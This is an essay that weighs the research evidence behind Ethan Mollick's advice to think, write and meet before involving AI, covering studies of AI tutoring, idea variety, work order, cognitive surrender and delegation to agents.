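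The Harvard experiment was a tougher test of AI tutoring than the Nigerian one. Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor that physics students used at home with active learning in class, in which students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. The students with the tutor learned more. Since the comparison students also had a lesson, extra teaching time can't explain the result as it could in Nigeria. But students at home could also choose how long to spend, as Contractor and Reyes point out, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of working at one's own pace.

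Mollick writes in One Useful Thing that AI combined with teacher guidance and "solid pedagogy" led to more learning in the Malaysian study, but he doesn't describe the study's design or give an effect size. Unless the comparison students had equally good guidance and teaching, the gain could have come from those instead of the AI, so this study adds little to his case.

### When ordinary ChatGPT helps

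Students can also learn more with a chatbot that isn't designed to tutor. At Middlebury College in Vermont, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 7.2 points above the control group's average of 56.3%. More of the ChatGPT group broke the rules during this test, which might account for about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

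The tasks were very different from those in the Turkish study, which may explain why the results seem opposite. Turkish students were practising methods they had already met, so an answer from GPT-4 replaced the practice. Middlebury students were meeting a topic for the first time, and most of those with access asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. The researchers had also told them that their main task was to learn. Because everyone had the same amount of time, students could put effort saved on writing into reading, and those with ChatGPT tended to do so.

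Students who used ChatGPT only to do the work for them submitted highly rated essays, but their advantage disappeared when they wrote unaided a week later. They were 9% of the AI users, probably about seven people, so the result is weak evidence by itself. It is consistent with the Turkish chat logs and with a study of Chinese secondary students, cited by Contractor and Reyes, where the exam losses from AI were concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest. AI users in that study who spent as long on homework as their classmates without AI scored just as well.

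## Mollick's advice to think, write and meet first, and the evidence for it

Mollick advises people to think, write and meet before they involve AI, but the evidence for this advice is uneven. One small experiment directly supports thinking first. A randomized trial shows that AI feedback on a finished draft helps, which supports writing first only indirectly. The advice to meet first is based mostly on Mollick's view of what meetings are for.

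### Think first: anchoring and ownership

Mollick tells readers to write down their own ideas, however rough, before asking AI to combine two of them or produce ten more like the best one. He wants to prevent anchoring, in which AI's suggestions crowd out a person's own, and the loss of interest that can follow when people don't feel the ideas are theirs.

Suppose Dana works at a town library and needs ideas for attracting teenagers. If she asks a chatbot first, it suggests a virtual reality corner, a gaming tournament and a recycling club. She likes the tournament, and when she tries to add her own ideas, she thinks of a chess night and a quiz. If she instead spends ten minutes writing down ideas first, she still thinks of the chess night, but she also remembers that the last bus leaves at 5:40, so teenagers from the villages can't stay after school. She writes "ask about a later bus", then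 asks the chatbot what she has missed, and it suggests the tournament as well.

Going first helped Dana because she knew something useful that the chatbot's list would not have reminded her of. Without such knowledge, she would have spent ten minutes on a chess night.

### How good and how varied AI's ideas are

Mollick's evidence that AI is worth consulting comes from tests of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. He reports that it beat 91% of people on a version of the Alternative Uses Test, which asks for unusual uses of a common object, and 99% on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. He also cites a contest at Wharton between GPT-4 and students in an innovation class.

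*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), which Mollick co-wrote, gives the full numbers for this comparison. In a 2021 course, fifty students proposed products for college students, each priced at $50 or less. The researchers drew 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 generate another 200 in 2023. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

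The students' ideas had an average purchase score of 40.4%, compared with 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas when it had the same prompt. GPT-4's average rose to 49.3% when the prompt also included six ideas that had done well in earlier classes. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4.

This counts against the advice to think first. Someone who wants one product that sells might do better to start with the AI's list, especially since the student ideas least like GPT-4's tended to get lower purchase scores. But those scores come from a survey, and the students' ideas had a clear advantage in variety.

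To measure variety, the team converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar each pair was. The diversity score is one minus the average similarity, so a higher score means a more varied set.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with random personas | 0.757 |
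| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023), plain prompt | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make ideas bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea from each separate chat | 0.452 |

The newest model the team tested came out in February 2025, so the gap may have closed since. But progress wasn't steady. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored only 0.495, partly because it repeatedly proposed desk organizers.

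In an earlier paper, Mollick, Meincke and Terwiesch found that a better prompt made GPT-4's ideas much more varied, though not quite as varied as the students'. The prompt, which Mollick reprints in One Useful Thing, asks for 100 short titles, then for changes that make them bolder and more different, and then for descriptions. A prompt of this type helped GPT-4o only a little in the 2026 study. Mollick also suggests follow-ups such as "Even more extreme", but these could make a list less varied. When the team had GPT-4o make its ideas bolder twice, many of the ideas involved scents.

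The lowest score in the table, from asking for one idea in each of 100 separate chats, is the most relevant to thinking first, because that is roughly what happens when everyone in a company asks the same chatbot the same question. Most of the lost variety came back when GPT-4o had to solve problems that students had picked. So people's own starting points seem to affect how varied a group's ideas are, even if the AI does the rest. But the students never worked with the model, so the study can't show how AI's ideas affect a person's thinking.

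According to *PAUSE*, Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that access to AI improved individual writers' stories but made the stories more alike, and a 2025 meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues confirmed the loss of variety across several kinds of creative work. But Contractor and Reyes found no such effect in their Middlebury students' essays. Perhaps an essay that explains gene editing has less room for variety than a short story.

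### Whether the order matters

Few experiments have varied the order of human and AI work. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, had 60 people think of arguments for a health claim, for example that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half only after saving three ideas of their own. The people who started alone produced more ideas, and their ideas overlapped less with GPT-4's. They also felt more ownership of their ideas and gave themselves more credit.

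This is the best direct support for Mollick's rule, but it is weaker than it looks. The people who started alone spent about 24% longer on the task, which could account for some of the extra ideas. The researchers measured overlap by shared wording, and people who started alone couldn't copy wording they hadn't seen yet. They also didn't test anyone without AI afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether starting alone affects lasting ability.

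Thinking first may also achieve little if people then leave the rest to the AI. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people for new uses for car parts such as cameras and speakers. One group wrote an idea and then had GPT-4.1 rewrite it. Experts rated these ideas higher than those of people without AI. But in a sample of 20 conversations, 90% of people accepted the rewrite without developing it further. The group's ideas also became more alike.

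Another group also wrote first, but GPT-4.1 responded with facts, analogies and questions. One participant who had proposed using car cameras for video calls learned that the cameras work in low light and turned the idea into a personal security system. This group's ideas were also better than those of people without AI, though by a smaller margin, and they became more varied. The participants felt more ownership of their ideas than those whose ideas the AI had rewritten, but found the task more demanding.

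Another group could chat with GPT-4.1 however they liked, without having to write an idea first. Their ideas were about as varied as those of the group that answered questions, but no better than those of people without AI. So who develops an idea seems to matter at least as much as who has it first. Maier and colleagues reached the same conclusions in a second experiment with 640 people, which gave every group the same word limit. In the first experiment, the rewriting group could write only ten words before the AI took over.

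### Write first: drafting as thinking

Mollick argues for writing first because a person who gets a draft from AI skips the thinking that drafting involves. In an interview for WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?*, he said that he doesn't even ask AI for a topic or an outline. Once he has a full draft, he asks it to point out what would confuse a non-technical reader, or to suggest 20 or 30 versions of a sentence that isn't working. He said writing first also has a more practical benefit, since his draft pulls the AI's later suggestions toward his own style.

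Mollick doesn't think the rule suits everyone. He told WBUR that writing is thinking for him but "not necessarily" for others, and that he sees little harm in having AI draft a stressful email to a boss if the sender has already thought the problem through. He cites no experiment for the claim that writing is thinking, and for details he refers readers to a report he generated with AI.

The evidence for using AI as a reader is better. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomized trial in a large undergraduate course, in which students who received AI-mediated feedback on their first drafts improved them more than students who received feedback only from people. Both groups wrote a first draft before getting feedback, so the trial can't show that drafting with AI would have been worse.

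There is also evidence against a strict version of the rule. Contractor and Reyes found that the Middlebury students who had been allowed to use ChatGPT also wrote better essays than the control group a week later, when they worked without it. Having ChatGPT explain the topic had probably given them more knowledge to draw on. *PAUSE* also cites a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues, who found larger gains in critical thinking when teachers deliberately gave AI the lower-level writing tasks and left analysis and revision to the students.

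These results suggest that people can safely use AI before they draft if they use it to understand the subject. The results don't settle whether a writer who starts from an AI draft ends up with different or shallower opinions, which is Mollick's real concern.

### Meet first: what a summary leaves out

Mollick objects that when an AI summary replaces a meeting, no exchange takes place, and this is hard to dispute. But he also points out that many real meetings look like what a wartime American manual recommended for sabotaging an office. People lose very little by skipping meetings like that.

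A summary can also lose information. *PAUSE* describes a 2025 study by Etkin and colleagues in which readers who already understood a topic did worse on comprehension tests with AI summaries than with the original text. Also in 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee found that language models often drop qualifiers when they summarize research. Neither study concerned meetings, but a meeting summary with the same fault could turn "we might delay the launch" into "we will delay the launch".

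Evidence on team output doesn't support meeting first. Mollick co-authored a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which 776 professionals developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026), pairs of AI systems that could criticize and refine their ideas beat pairs of people on creativity and novelty. A manager who cared only about the next proposal could reasonably conclude that the team needed fewer meetings.

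Both experiments measured output, not what the participants could do later without AI. Meeting first may also help colleagues learn from each other and make them work harder on a plan they helped to make, but Mollick gives no evidence for either benefit in his essay. He also reports no test of AI as a facilitator or devil's advocate, though those uses look promising because AI that asks questions succeeded in Maier and colleagues' experiment.

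### Whether the choice is really the user's

Mollick ends his essay by telling readers that their thinking is up to them. Meghna Chakrabarti, who interviewed him for WBUR, objected that people would have to overcome their laziness to use AI as he recommends. He answered that people rarely consider which processes matter to them, and that AI forces them to ask whether a human needs to do a task at all. The question is useful, but it doesn't help someone who has decided a task matters and still lets the chatbot do it.

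Research on cognitive surrender makes the objection stronger. Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant secretly set up to give some wrong answers. When the assistant was wrong, people who had it did worse than people working alone. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced the effect but did not remove it, so a resolution to think harder probably wouldn't remove it either. Mollick's own warning about students with good intentions supports the same conclusion.

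Many students do seem to avoid handing their writing over to AI, though. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students reported using AI for 59 of 129 first drafts of a proposal essay, but they said it had written part or all of the text in only eight. For most of the rest, they had used it to improve their writing. Students may underreport how often AI writes for them.

Mollick could also reply that people can make the right choice once, by picking a tool that enforces it, rather than every time they open a chatbot. The supporting experiments used tools like this. Qin and colleagues' software kept GPT-4 closed until participants had saved three ideas, so they didn't need willpower. Maier and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to ask questions, much as Bastani and colleagues instructed GPT Tutor to give hints. So the evidence supports tools that enforce Mollick's advice better than it supports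 the advice alone.

### What "write first" means when an agent does the whole task

Mollick had been giving both halves of this advice for some time. Willison quotes him in June 2024 on the principle from his book *Co-Intelligence* that readers should "always invite AI to the table". That October, Mollick warned that students who use AI as a crutch "don't learn anything".

In December 2024, Mollick's One Useful Thing post *15 Times to Use AI, and 5 Not To* advised against using AI to learn new ideas or "when the effort is the point". It recommended AI for brainstorming because it could supply hundreds of ideas that "do not meaningfully repeat", and a footnote to that claim gave his special prompt. Seven months later, he complained that AI's ideas returned to the same themes "over and over". The December list mostly sorted tasks into those to give to AI and those to keep. The July 2025 essay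 put more weight on order, and let AI help with almost anything once the person had gone first.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make that order harder to keep. By November 2025, Mollick was describing the person's role as directing AI's work instead of fixing its mistakes. In October 2026, he distinguished three ways of working. "Centaurs" divide a task with AI, "cyborgs" pass it back and forth, and "conjurers" delegate all of it and evaluate the result. He called conjuring the most powerful, but warned that people lose control over how the AI gets its results.

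Someone who hands a task to an agent doesn't write a draft, so they can't follow the advice to "write first" literally. The nearest equivalent is to write down the goal, the signs of a good answer and a guess at the result before starting the agent. That would at least give them something to compare with the agent's work, which people who surrender to AI don't have.

Another option is to reserve one stage of the work for yourself. In *Mollik’s centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers in practice*, Arnold (2026) applies Mollick's categories to her own research. She reads her interview-style data and labels its themes herself before she will consider using AI to refine the labels, but she gives AI all the circulars she receives each week. This is closer to Mollick's December 2024 list than to his later rule, because she decides which work to do herself before she decides the order in which she and AI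 will work.

Conjuring also requires the ability to judge the result, which people usually learn by doing the work. Mollick wrote in December 2024 that AI is most useful to people expert enough to spot its mistakes, and least helpful in "the deep work that made us experts". He became an expert before agents existed, but an analyst who delegates every report from the first day on the job might never learn to recognize a bad one.

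Mollick is aware of the problem. *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026), a conversation between the two, lists "Deskilling and Never Skilling" among its topics, and Penguin presents *Co-Existence* as a guide to, among other things, staying in charge of one's own thinking. An experienced analyst may only need to set the goal and check the result, but a beginner probably still needs to write some whole reports without an agent, even when the agent would write them better.
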